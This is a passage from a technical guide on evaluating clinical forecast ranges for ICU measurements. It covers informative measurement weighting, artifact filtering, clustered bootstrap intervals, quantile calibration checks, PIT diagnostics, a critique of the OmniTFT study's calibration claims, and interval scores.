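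The timing of a test can be more informative than its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, most of them not in intensive care. Of the 174 types of test whose result or timing helped to predict whether patients were alive three years later, timing was the better predictor for 118. For example, doctors seldom order a white blood cell count at 4 am unless the patient seems ill. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm.

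Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) found a similar signal in intensive care in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*. They predicted death in the next 12 hours for 23,426 MIMIC-III patients from how often staff took each measurement and how many hours had none, without using the values themselves. The predictions scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for a model that used the values. Measurement also varied for reasons other than illness. After adjustment for severity, Black patients had 32.8 blood pressure readings in the first day, and white patients had 34.2.

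Suppose a model forecasts creatinine for 1,000 patients. Its ranges would contain the true value for 65% of the 200 unstable patients and 85% of the 800 stable ones, or 81% overall. At the target time, clinicians test 60% of the unstable patients and 15% of the stable ones, which gives 120 results from each group. Coverage among these results is 75%, six points lower than among all patients.

If the evaluator can estimate each patient's probability of measurement, weighting can correct the difference. Let h be 1 if a result fell within its range and 0 if it didn't, and let p be the probability that clinicians would have taken that measurement. Weighted coverage is then

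Σ(h/p) ÷ Σ(1/p),

where both sums run over the measured results. Each result from an unstable patient counts 1/0.60 = 1.67 times, and each from a stable patient counts 1/0.15 = 6.67 times. The weighted groups regain their true sizes of 200 and 800, and coverage returns to 81%.

*A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (2024) describes a version of this method for irregular health records, in which the estimated rate of measurement can depend on a patient's history and earlier results. In *Accounting For Informative Sampling When Learning to Forecast Treatment Outcomes Over Time*, Vanderschueren, Curth and colleagues (2023) used similar weights to train a forecasting model and found them effective in simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes.

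Weighting fails if the decision to measure depends on something missing from the record. Suppose some of the stable patients look unwell to their doctors, and these tend to be the ones whose creatinine has moved outside its forecast range. If doctors test 30% of the stable patients whose values are outside the range and 12% of the others, coverage is 69% among the group's test results but 85% in the whole group. The weights can correct the group's share of the results but not the coverage within it, so the overall estimate is 69% instead of 81%. The estimate can also be too high, for example if most tests are routine checks on patients whom nobody expects to change.

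We can't tell from the measured data which of these is happening. *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (2022) therefore recommends recalculating the result under a range of assumptions about how strongly measurement depends on the unseen value. Weighting can't recover information about patients who had no chance of a test. For patients with a very small chance, it makes the estimate unstable, because a result that had a 1% chance of being measured counts as much as 100 results that were certain to be measured.

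Whether to weight the coverage depends on how the forecasts will be used. Clinicians who compare each range with the next laboratory result need the unweighted coverage, because it describes the results they will see. Those who might skip a blood test because the forecast range looks safe need coverage for the unmeasured values, which is much harder to establish. Using forecasts this way could also change the pattern of testing. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, warns that a model that relies on this pattern may do worse once people know what it predicts and measure differently.

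### Faulty readings from arterial lines

An arterial line measures pressure through a fluid-filled tube that connects the artery to a sensor. Movement, blood sampling, flushing the tube or a sensor at the wrong height can cause false readings. Li, Mark and Clifford (2009), in *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models*, identified six general types of artifact in over 6,000 hours of intensive care recordings. According to *Towards the automatic detection and correction of abnormal arterial pressure waveforms* (2024), up to a third of critically ill patients have an underdamped line, which exaggerates systolic pressure but has relatively little effect on MAP.

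Pasma and colleagues had observers watch the monitors during 88 operations to measure how common artifacts are. Of 5,711 one-minute pressure values, 6.1% included some artifact, and 2.1% included more than 30 seconds of it. A researcher later reviewed the stored values with the full health record but without the observers' notes. The researcher caught 38 of the 118 values with more than 30 seconds of artifact and flagged 86 others that did not have that much. A sensor at the wrong height was the most common cause of the longer artifacts, and the researcher caught 20 of those 37 values. The researcher caught 11 of the 64 caused by blood sampling, movement or sensor trouble, or a simultaneous cuff measurement.

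Researchers usually remove artifacts with simple rules that vary by study. *Intraoperative arterial pressure and delayed cerebral ischemia* describes a filter that removes pressures below 20 or above 300 mmHg, unexplained jumps of more than 30 mmHg between readings ten seconds apart, and readings unchanged for more than five minutes. The filter in *Exploration of surgical blood pressure management and expected motor recovery* removes MAP values below 10 or above 200 mmHg and jumps of more than 40 mmHg between readings a minute apart. If MAP fell from 75 to 40 mmHg between two readings, the first filter would remove the fall unless staff had noted a cause, while the second would keep it.

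No method for handling artifacts has proved best. Bergmann, Vakitbilir and colleagues (2025), in *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals*, reviewed 73 studies and found the methods hard to compare and too little tested on outside data. One rule-based filter for preterm infants caught 94% of artifacts but also rejected 20% of valid readings. Another, for surgical patients, caught 87% of artifacts and rejected fewer than 1% of valid readings.

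Filtering too little can lower measured coverage, and filtering too much can raise it. If a model's ranges contain 80% of genuine readings and 2% of the test values are artifacts outside the ranges, measured coverage is 78.4%. If a filter deletes genuine falls in pressure that make up 2% of the readings, and all of them were misses, measured coverage rises to 81.6%. Deleting genuine readings is more dangerous than keeping artifacts because it hides the emergencies for which staff most need a warning.

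An evaluator should therefore choose the filter before seeing any forecasts and report coverage with and without it. Zhao kept all values between 20 and 200 mmHg in the main analysis and removed windows with large jumps only in a separate check. That second filter depended on readings taken after the forecast origin, so a live system could not use it to decide when to issue a forecast.

### Counting windows or counting patients

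The usual coverage figure pools all windows, so each patient counts in proportion to the number of windows they contribute. Stays vary greatly in length. In Liu and colleagues' cohort, the median stay was 2.3 days but the mean was 4.1, because a minority stayed much longer. In Allyn and colleagues' study, only 9% of stays lasted more than a week.

Suppose 90 patients with short stays contribute 10 windows each, with 85% coverage, and 10 patients with long stays contribute 200 each, with 70% coverage. If each window counts equally, coverage is (765 + 1,400) ÷ 2,900 = 75%. If the evaluator calculates coverage for each patient and then averages across patients, it is 83.5%. The first figure is lower because the long-stay patients are a tenth of the group but supply 69% of the windows.

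Coverage can be averaged over windows, which shows how often the ranges that staff see on the screen will be right, or over patients, which shows how well the forecasts serve the average patient. Zhao averaged over patients for both coverage and forecast error. Reporting both the window and patient averages is best, because a large gap between them means that coverage differs between short and long stays. For laboratory values, averaging over patients has the drawback that a patient with a single result has a coverage of either 0% or 100% and counts as much as one with fifty.

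### How precisely a test measures coverage

Suppose a test includes 500 patients with 30 windows each, and 80% of the 15,000 outcomes fall within their ranges. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 15,000) = 0.33 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend 0.6 points either way.

A patient's forecast windows aren't independent, because neighboring windows overlap and even separate ones come from the same body. If the patient's blood pressure is below the forecast range at noon, it will probably be below the range at 1 pm too, so misses tend to cluster.

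Let v be the variance of a single outcome scored as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and let ρ be the correlation between two such scores from the same patient. For a patient with m windows, the variance of the number of hits is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the multiple by which clustering increases the variance. With 30 windows per patient and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 15,000 windows therefore give about as much information as 2,200 independent ones, and the margin of error is 0.64 × √6.8, or about ±1.7 points. A coverage of 78.8% is compatible with 80% under this margin, although it would look like a clear failure if the clustering were ignored.

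Extra windows from the same patients add little precision. Using 60 windows per patient instead of 30 would shrink the margin only from 1.67 to 1.62 points, whereas doubling the number of patients would shrink it to 1.18. However many windows a patient contributes, they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent windows, which is five in this example.

The formula assumes that every patient has the same number of windows and that any two of a patient's windows are equally correlated, but neither is true of real stays. If the mean and standard deviation of the number of windows per patient were both 30, the usual approximation would give a design effect of 12.8 for pooled coverage and a margin of 2.3 points.

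A bootstrap that resamples whole patients avoids both assumptions. For a test with 500 patients, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500 patients at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all of the windows of each patient drawn, as many times as the patient was drawn.
3. Calculate coverage for this new sample, using the same weighting as in the main result.
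4. Repeat the process 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

Resampling whole patients keeps each patient's windows together, so the clusters of misses carry over into every sample. Resampling individual windows would break up these clusters and bring back the misleading margin of 0.6 points. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* reports intervals for the coverage of 14 variables from 1,000 resamples of patients, and Zhao used 2,000. To compare two models, the evaluator should calculate their difference within each resample, so that both are tested on the same patients.

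The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. Training the same network again from a different random start would give somewhat different ranges, so Liu and colleagues trained each network three times and resampled the training runs along with the stays. Staff at the same hospital also treat and measure patients in similar ways, so estimating coverage at hospitals outside the test would require resampling whole hospitals, with data from many of them. A confidence interval based on one hospital's data, however narrow, does not show how coverage would change at another.

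## Checking coverage, quantile by quantile

Once the evaluator has fixed the test set, most of the work is counting. Suppose a model made 1,000 MAP forecasts, and that 40 readings fell at or below their own P10, 353 at or below their P50 and 840 at or below their P90. The procedure is:

1. Divide each count by the number of readings. The hit rates are 4.0%, 35.3% and 84.0%.
2. Subtract the labels of 10%, 50% and 90%. The gaps are −6.0, −14.7 and −6.0 percentage points.
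3. Calculate coverage, the share of readings from P10 to P90. If no reading equals its P10 exactly, this is the P90 hit rate minus the P10 hit rate, or 80%.
4. Put a confidence interval around each figure by resampling whole patients.

A negative gap means the quantile was too low, because fewer readings than expected fell at or below it, and a positive gap means it was too high.

All three quantiles in this example were too low, yet coverage was exactly 80%. Only 40 readings fell below the range and 160 fell above it, instead of 100 on each side, and the two errors cancel. Coverage stays at 80% whenever the P10 and P90 hit rates are off by the same number of points in the same direction. For this reason, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, define a calibrated interval by the share of outcomes on each side of it as well as its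 coverage.

Staff using this model would worry too much about low pressure and too little about high pressure. If instead 160 readings fell below the range and 40 above it, coverage would still be 80%, but pressures below P10 would be 60% more common than forecast.

Gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. With a true hit rate of 10%, 1,000 independent readings give a 95% margin of ±1.9 points. If the readings cluster by patient as in the earlier example, with a design effect of 6.8, the margin is ±4.9 points, still smaller than the 6-point gap.

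### The four-bin check

P10, P50 and P90 divide the scale into four bins. If a model is calibrated, about 100 of 1,000 readings should fall at or below P10, 400 between P10 and P50, 400 between P50 and P90, and 100 above P90. The table shows the counts to expect from some common errors, assuming MAP is normally distributed around the correct median with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg.

| Forecasts | Up to P10 | P10 to P50 | P50 to P90 | Above P90 | Coverage |
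|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Ranges 30% too narrow | 185 | 315 | 315 | 185 | 63% |
| Ranges 40% too wide | 36 | 464 | 464 | 36 | 93% |
| All quantiles 3 mmHg too low | 49 | 305 | 464 | 182 | 77% |
| Opening example | 40 | 313 | 487 | 160 | 80% |

Too many readings fall in the outer bins when the ranges are too narrow, and too few when they are too wide. If the forecasts are shifted upward, too many readings fall in the bottom bin and too few in the top one, and a downward shift does the reverse. The opening example combines a shift of 3 mmHg with ranges that are 7% too wide. The shift alone would reduce coverage to 77%, but the extra width brings it back to 80%.

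The middle bins provide a check on P50, which does not affect coverage. With counts of 100, 480, 320 and 100, P10 and P90 have exactly the right hit rates, but 58% of readings fall at or below P50, so the median forecast is too high.

Surpluses in both outer bins can come from ranges that are too narrow or from forecasts that are biased in opposite directions for different patients. Suppose every range has the correct width, but the forecasts are 8 mmHg too high for half of the patients and 8 mmHg too low for the other half. The pooled counts are then 200, 300, 300 and 200. A developer who concluded that the ranges were too narrow could widen them until coverage reached 80%, but every median would still be off by 8 mmHg. Repeating the count within groups of patients would reveal the opposite biases.

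A chi-square test can show whether the four counts differ from the expected ones by more than chance. The statistic is

Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected,

and for a calibrated model with independent readings, it exceeds 7.8 in only 5% of tests. For the opening example it is 36 + 18.9 + 18.9 + 36 = 110. Dividing by the design effect of 6.8 gives a rough correction for clustering, and the result of 16 is still well above the threshold. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute, which has used the test on weather forecasts, gives a conservative rule of thumb that each bin should have an expected count above 5. Since the outer bins hold 10% each, that means more than 50 readings.

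For smaller samples, Resin (2023, *Model Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*) recommends exact tests, which calculate the probabilities directly instead of approximating them. Researchers who score human experts' quantile forecasts use a similar test on the same kind of bins.

In very large samples, the test can reject a model for a very small error. If 100,000 independent readings fell into the bins in shares of 10.5%, 39.5%, 39.5% and 10.5%, the statistic would be 62.5. The test would firmly reject the model because its coverage is 79% instead of 80%, a difference few clinicians would notice. The evaluator should therefore judge a model by the size of the gaps and use the test only to check whether chance could explain them.

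### The probability integral transform

The four bins are a coarse version of a standard diagnostic. If a model gives a full distribution F for each forecast, the evaluator can calculate the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the probability that the model assigned to values at or below the outcome y. For a normal forecast with a mean of 71 mmHg and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, a reading of 58 has a PIT of 0.05, a reading of 71 has 0.50 and a reading of 88 has 0.98.

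Calibrated forecasts give a flat histogram of PIT values. Ranges that are too narrow make it U-shaped, because too many outcomes fall in the tails of their forecast distributions. Ranges that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are consistently too high or too low make the histogram slope.

A forecast with only three quantiles shows which bin a reading's PIT is in, but not its exact value. A reading at or below P10 has a PIT between 0 and 0.1, and one between P10 and P50 has a PIT between 0.1 and 0.5. To draw the four shares as a histogram, the evaluator must divide each by the width of its bin. Otherwise, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would show a hump. For the ranges that are 30% too narrow, the outer bars are 0.185 ÷ 0.1 = 1.85 high and the inner bars 0.315 ÷ 0.4 = 0.79.

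A histogram's appearance also depends on its number of bars. Resin describes a rarely used alternative that avoids bins by plotting, for each level τ, the share of PIT values at or below τ. This share is the hit rate of the quantile at level τ, so P10, P50 and P90 give three points on the curve. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. If the ranges are too narrow, the curve is above the diagonal at P10 and below it at P90. In the opening example, all three points are below the diagonal.

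*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a software package that draws PIT histograms and plots interval coverage and quantile hit rates. Shading in the plots distinguishes models whose ranges are too wide from those whose ranges are too narrow.

The order of the PIT values matters too. A good model forecasting at 3 pm can take the 2 pm reading into account, so an error in the noon forecast of that reading should not predict an error in the 3 pm forecast. As Resin notes, an ideal forecaster's PIT values are independent once they are far enough apart in time relative to the horizon. If a patient's readings stay below P10 all afternoon, the model has not corrected for its earlier errors, even if the histogram for the whole test set is flat.

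### Two summary figures

An evaluator who compares several models on eight measurements may want one figure for each. *Beyond Accuracy* uses two. Let h(q) be the hit rate of the quantile at level q. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) is the average gap between hit rates and labels, ignoring their signs:

PCE = (1/|Q|) Σ |q − h(q)|,

where the sum runs over the set of levels Q, and |Q| is the number of levels. The paper uses nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. PCE is 0 for perfect hit rates and 0.5 if every outcome falls below all of the quantiles or above all of them. As a loose guide, the paper considers values below 0.05 much better calibrated than values above 0.15.

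The centered calibration error (CCE) compares the nominal coverage s of each central interval with its empirical coverage c(s), keeping the sign:

CCE = (1/|S|) Σ (s − c(s)).

The paper averages over intervals of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A positive CCE means that too few outcomes fell inside the intervals, and a negative CCE means that too many did. With only P10, P50 and P90, PCE has three terms and CCE has one. For the forecasts in the earlier table, the results are:

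| Forecasts | PCE | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Ranges 30% too narrow | 0.057 | +0.17 |
| Ranges 40% too wide | 0.042 | −0.13 |
| All quantiles 3 mmHg too low | 0.093 | +0.03 |
| Opening example | 0.089 | 0 |

The opening example has a CCE of exactly zero, because CCE is based on coverage and misses the same errors. PCE detects the error but not its direction. It can also be low when the ranges are poor. Ranges that are 40% too wide cover 93% of readings, but their PCE is below 0.05 because their P50 is correct and lowers the average. The three signed gaps take little more space than a PCE and show which quantile is wrong.

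Random variation raises PCE because PCE ignores the sign of each error, so chance errors don't cancel. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, PCE calculated separately for each patient from 10 independent readings averages about 0.09. The evaluator should therefore pool the patients' readings before calculating PCE, and compare the result with the value expected from chance alone.

*Beyond Accuracy* relies on these measures because common scores, such as the average pinball loss, mix calibration with accuracy. On a dataset of glucose readings taken every five minutes, ARIMA, a classical statistical model, looked like the best calibrated of seven models by a scaled pinball loss, but not by PCE. The study's five pretrained models had PCEs close to or below 0.05 on all six datasets except one of patent counts, and none was clearly better calibrated than the others.

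### Quantile reliability diagrams

A hit rate of 10% for P10 is an average over all of its values, low and high. Suppose a model's P10 for MAP takes three values equally often:

| P10 forecast (mmHg) | Correct P10 (mmHg) | Readings at or below the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 57 | 2.8% |
| 60 | 60.5 | 8.9% |
| 68 | 65 | 18.2% |

The overall hit rate is 10%, but the forecasts are too extreme. When the model gives a P10 of 68, staff might conclude that the chance of a reading of 68 or lower is only one in ten, when it is nearly one in five. The true P10 for these patients is 65, the usual limit for low pressure.

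A quantile reliability diagram shows this kind of error. The horizontal axis shows the forecast quantile, and the vertical axis shows the quantile of the outcomes that followed forecasts of about that value. Where points lie on the diagonal, staff can use the forecast without adjusting it. In the example, the points (52, 57), (60, 60.5) and (68, 65) form a line flatter than the diagonal. Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Model diagnostics and forecast evaluation for quantiles*, use these diagrams to check conditional calibration, a stronger requirement than the right overall hit rate.

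Real forecasts take many values, so the evaluator has to decide which ones to group together, and different groupings can give different pictures. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, let the data determine the groups with a method called isotonic regression. It assumes only that higher forecasts should go with outcomes that are at least as high. For P10, it works as follows:

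1. Sort the cases by their P10 forecast and treat each distinct forecast value as a group.
2. Calculate the 10% quantile of the outcomes in each group.
3. If a group has a higher outcome quantile than the next group up, merge the two and recalculate.
4. Repeat until the outcome quantiles never fall as the forecasts rise.

For example, if the outcome quantile is 61 for forecasts of 58 but 60 for forecasts of 62, the method merges the two groups. This produces a rising staircase that the evaluator can compare with the diagonal.

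Resin applied the method to data on the incomes and food spending of 235 working-class households in 19th-century Europe. A straight-line model of the 10% quantile had nearly perfect coverage on households left out of the fitting, but its reliability diagram departed from the diagonal. This conditional miscalibration accounted for 5.5 of the model's average pinball loss of 17.5. Fitting the line to the logarithms of income and spending reduced the miscalibration to 3.2 and the loss to 15.2. A third, more flexible model followed the diagonal perfectly on the households used to fit it but had the highest loss of the three, 18.3, on those left out. A reliability diagram drawn from training data therefore doesn't show whether a model is calibrated on new data.

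The diagrams require more data than a hit rate does. Only one reading in ten should fall at or below P10, so a step based on 50 readings depends on about five that do. Resin's diagrams include 90% consistency bands, which show how far the staircase could depart from the diagonal by chance. For intensive care data, these bands will be too narrow unless they account for the clustering of readings within patients.

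### Readings that equal a quantile

Monitors record oxygen saturation in whole percents, so many readings equal a forecast quantile exactly. Suppose readings for a group of similar patients have this distribution, and the model has learned it perfectly:

| Saturation (%) | 92 or lower | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of readings | 3% | 4% | 11% | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% | 10% | 8% |

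The correct P10 is 94, the lowest value with at least 10% of readings at or below it. Only 7% of readings are below 94, but 18% are at or below it, so the hit rate of even a correct P10 appears 8 points too high if readings equal to 94 are counted. The correct P90 is 99. The range from 94 to 99 covers 85% of readings if those equal to either end count as inside and 64% if they count as outside.

The simplest solution is to report both the share of readings below each quantile and the share at or below it. A quantile passes if its nominal percentage lies between the two shares or equals either one. Here, 7% of readings are below P10 and 18% are at or below it, so P10 passes. Resin plots the two shares as the ends of a vertical line, which should cross the diagonal. Allen and colleagues' definition of calibration implies a similar rule for coverage, that 80% should lie between the share of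 readings strictly inside the P10 to P90 range and the share inside it or at its ends. Researchers often require only that coverage be at least 80%, but a range that is much too wide would pass that test.

Decimal forecasts don't avoid the problem. In this example, a P10 of 93.9 has a hit rate of 7% and a P10 of 94.1 has a hit rate of 18%, although no clinician would care about the difference between the two forecasts. Rounding the forecasts to whole percents before counting gives both the same hit rate and matches what staff would see on a screen that displays whole numbers.

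If the model gives a full distribution, the evaluator can instead randomize the PIT. The model assigns a probability of 0.07 to values below 94 and 0.18 to values of 94 or lower, so each reading of 94 gets a PIT drawn at random between 0.07 and 0.18. About 3/11 of these readings get a PIT of 0.10 or lower. They make up 3% of all readings, which brings the P10 hit rate to 7% + 3% = 10%. A model that outputs only P10, P50 and P90 doesn't supply the two probabilities, so the evaluator should report both the share of readings below P10 and the share at or below it.

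Ties, where an outcome equals a forecast quantile, can also make a chi-square test reject a well-calibrated model. In Resin's household data, the flexible model was perfectly calibrated on the households used to fit it, but many of its quantiles equaled the observed spending. The usual test gave a p-value of 0.0004, normally strong evidence of miscalibration. Resin proposed assigning each tied outcome to whichever neighboring bin makes the counts fit best, which raised the p-value to 1.0. On the households left out of the fitting, where the model was miscalibrated, this method still gave a p-value of 0.0015. Resin presents these results as preliminary and warns that the method may be too lenient.

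How much ties matter depends on the measurement. If MAP forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, only about 2% of whole-number readings will equal their P10. If a laboratory reports creatinine to one decimal place, a range of 0.8 to 1.0 mg/dL contains three possible results, so ties can matter as much as they do for oxygen saturation. Saturation also cannot exceed 100%, so if P90 is 100%, every reading is at or below it. That P90 is still correct as long as no more than 90% of readings are below 100%.

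### OmniTFT's smooth but unevenly calibrated ranges

The two published versions of the OmniTFT study reach different conclusions about the model's forecast ranges. Xu and colleagues developed the model on 13,277 MIMIC-IV admissions, using 9,294 for training, 2,655 for validation and 1,328 for testing. They also tested it on 4,188 admissions from MIMIC-III and 23,238 from eICU. All the patients had sepsis, acute kidney injury or acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, so the results may not apply to intensive care patients in general.

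The model forecasts eight quantities. One of them, the SF ratio, is oxygen saturation divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air that the patient breathes. A saturation of 96% on 40% oxygen gives a ratio of 96 ÷ 0.4 = 240, and a lower ratio means that the lungs are working less well. For vital signs and the SF ratio, the model uses 12 hours of history to forecast the next two hours in 10-minute steps. For laboratory values, it uses 24 hours of history to forecast the next 24 in two-hour steps. The average errors of its P50 forecasts were:

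| Measurement | Horizon | MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (mmHg) | 2 hours | 5.05 | 6.47 | 4.98 |
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 2 hours | 4.12 | 6.29 | 6.65 |
| Oxygen saturation (percentage points) | 2 hours | 1.04 | 1.90 | 2.15 |
| Respiratory rate (breaths/min) | 2 hours | 1.72 | 2.75 | 2.28 |
| Temperature (°C) | 2 hours | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| SF ratio | 2 hours | 16.5 | 20.2 | 22.3 |
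| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 24 hours | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 24 hours | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

All eight forecasts share one network, with a separate output layer for each measurement. Training minimized the pinball loss plus three penalties, which shrink the influence of rare categories, concentrate the network on fewer groups of inputs, and align its attention with sudden changes in its internal state. None of the penalties favors correct hit rates, and the rebalanced training data could also have distorted the quantiles.

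In a November 2025 preprint, Xu and colleagues judged the ranges "reliably calibrated" because they widened smoothly as the horizon grew. Their evidence was a figure showing one example forecast per measurement, each from a patient whose forecast error was close to the average. But the width of a range depends only on the forecast, so it can't show how often outcomes fall inside. In the earlier example of MAP changing at random every half hour, the correct range extends 5.1, 7.3, 8.9 and 10.3 mmHg either side of the median at the four steps over two hours. A model that halved these widths would also produce smoothly widening ranges, but they would cover only 48% of readings at every step.

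The examples could not have measured coverage either. A two-hour forecast in 10-minute steps has at most 12 outcomes, all from the same patient, and a forecast that misses one reading tends to miss the neighboring ones too. Choosing patients with average errors also excludes the largest misses, which determine whether the outer quantiles are right.

The journal version of October 2026 withdrew the claim. It reports that the hit rates of P10 and P90 were close to their labels for several measurements but further off for the P90 of temperature and the P10 of the SF ratio, particularly in the outside databases. Both versions give the hit rates in supplementary tables. A hospital considering the model should start with those tables, since "close" could mean a gap of one point or five. The preprint lists hit rates for P10 and P90 among the tables' contents, but not for P50, so a hospital can use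 them to check both ends of each range but not to do the full four-bin check.

Both failures affect the end of the range that would warn of trouble. Too few temperatures in the outside databases fell at or below P90, so high temperatures were more common than forecast. The P10 of the SF ratio marks how far a patient's oxygenation might plausibly fall. This ratio changes whenever staff adjust the oxygen supply. If saturation stays at 96%, raising the oxygen from 40% to 60% lowers the ratio from 240 to 160. If hospitals differ in how readily they do this, a P10 learned at one may not fit another, although the study did not test this explanation.

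The problem with temperature was hard to see from the point errors. The average error was below 1°C in all three databases and was lower in MIMIC-III than in the hospital data used for training. P50 can be accurate while P90 is too low, because a small share of high temperatures barely changes the average error but greatly changes the P90 hit rate.

Eight measurements in three databases, with two outer quantiles each, give 48 hit rates. Even if every quantile were correct, two or three of these rates would be expected to fall outside their 95% margins by chance. Large gaps, and gaps that recur in more than one database, are therefore stronger evidence of miscalibration than a single rate just outside its margin.

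Xu and colleagues now advise evaluating recalibration for each measurement and each site before clinical use. A single correction for the whole model would not be enough. Widening every range might bring the share of temperatures at or below the P90 up to 90%, but it would also worsen the calibration of quantiles that were already close to their labels.

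## Scoring width and coverage together

Coverage cannot distinguish between two MAP models that both have the right hit rates, even if one gives ranges that average 20 mmHg wide and the other gives every patient the population range of 61 to 90 mmHg.

Most comparisons are harder than this because the models differ in both coverage and width. One model might cover 80% of readings with ranges of 26 mmHg and the other 76% with ranges of 20 mmHg. To choose between them, an evaluator has to decide how much extra width to accept for a few more points of coverage.

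Average width can mislead even when coverage is equal. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process that is much more variable at some times than at others. They compared three kinds of 95% interval, each covering between 94.9% and 95.1% of outcomes. Intervals based on the true quantiles at each moment were 4.00 units wide on average, and population intervals were 5.45. The narrowest, at 3.79, came from a formula that minimizes average width for a given coverage. It does this by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict. A MAP model built this way would give the least stable patients its narrowest intervals.

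### Reporting width

Evaluations should report width in the units that staff use, such as mmHg or mg/dL, separately for each measurement and horizon. The average alone is not enough, because ranges that are all 20 mmHg wide have the same average width as an equal mix of 10 mmHg and 30 mmHg ranges. Also reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles of the widths shows how much width varies between patients.

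Dividing the width of a forecast interval by the width of the population range makes it easier to compare different measurements. For the first model above, this gives 20 ÷ 29 = 69%. *Beyond Accuracy* averages a similar ratio over four intervals, from the 20% interval to the 80% interval. For glucose up to 64 readings (more than five hours) ahead, the intervals of five pretrained models were 76% to 100% as wide as the spread of the observed values, so most of them narrowed the range of likely values very little.

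Many engineering papers instead divide the interval width by the range of the measurement, from the lowest value in the data to the highest, so the result depends on the most extreme readings. If MAP runs from 20 to 200 mmHg, a width of 20 mmHg becomes 0.11, but one artifact of 300 mmHg left in the data would reduce it to 0.07.

### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number, and lower is better. For an 80% interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is:

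- u − l if y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + 10(l − y) if y is below it
- (u − l) + 10(y − u) if y is above it

In general, the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the share of outcomes meant to fall outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the multiplier is 10.

The table compares the range from the earlier example, 62 to 82, with a wider one:

| Observed MAP (mmHg) | Score of 62 to 82 | Score of 55 to 90 |
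|---|---|---|
| 71 | 20 | 35 |
| 61 | 30 | 35 |
| 58 | 60 | 35 |
| 40 | 240 | 185 |

For a reading of 58 mmHg, the narrower range misses by 4 mmHg and scores 20 + 10 × 4 = 60, while the wider range contains the reading and scores only its width, 35. For a reading of 61 mmHg, the narrower range scores better because its 1 mmHg miss adds 10 points, less than the 15 mmHg difference in width. The narrower range scores worse once it misses by more than 1.5 mmHg.

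The score is ten times the sum of the pinball losses for P10 and P90. With a reading of 58 and the range 62 to 82, the P10 loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the P90 loss is 0.1 × 24 = 2.4, which add up to 6. For the wider range, the losses are 0.3 and 3.2, which add up to 3.5. In general, when y is inside the interval from l to u, the two losses are 0.1(y − l) and 0.1(u − y), which add up to a tenth of the width. When y is below the interval, they add up to a tenth of the width plus the distance l − y. Some authors double the pinball loss, so an evaluator should check the definition before comparing figures from different papers.

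The penalty grows with the distance outside the range, so the score distinguishes a MAP of 58 from a MAP of 40, which a coverage count does not. Artifacts can also raise the score sharply. A false reading of 20 mmHg would give the narrower range a score of 20 + 10 × 42 = 440. If one reading in a hundred were like this, the average score would rise by about 4, which is more than the difference between many competing models. The evaluator should therefore report scores with and without the artifact filter, as with coverage.

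Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that for intervals with equal probability in each tail, the interval score is essentially the only suitable score that doesn't change when the same constant is added to all forecasts and outcomes. They also proved that no suitable score exists for the shortest interval with a given coverage, at least for the distributions that matter in practice. For a skewed measurement such as creatinine, the shortest 80% interval differs from the P10 to P90 interval, so a developer who aims for the shortest one has no suitable score to test it with.

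### Why misreporting cannot improve a proper score

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The interval score is proper because it is a multiple of the sum of two pinball losses, each of which is lowest on average at the true quantile. For example, lowering P10 by 1 mmHg adds 1 to the width and takes 10 off the penalty if the reading falls below P10, so it improves the expected score only if the chance of such a reading is more than one in ten.

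The next table gives the average score for the forecasts from the four-bin check, again assuming that MAP is normally distributed around the correct median with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg.

| Forecasts | Coverage | Width (mmHg) | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 20.5 | 7.6 | 28.1 |
| Ranges 30% too narrow | 63% | 14.4 | 16.2 | 30.5 |
| Ranges 40% too wide | 93% | 28.7 | 2.3 | 31.0 |
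| All quantiles 3 mmHg too low | 77% | 20.5 | 9.6 | 30.1 |
| Shifted and 7% too wide | 80% | 22.0 | 8.0 | 30.0 |

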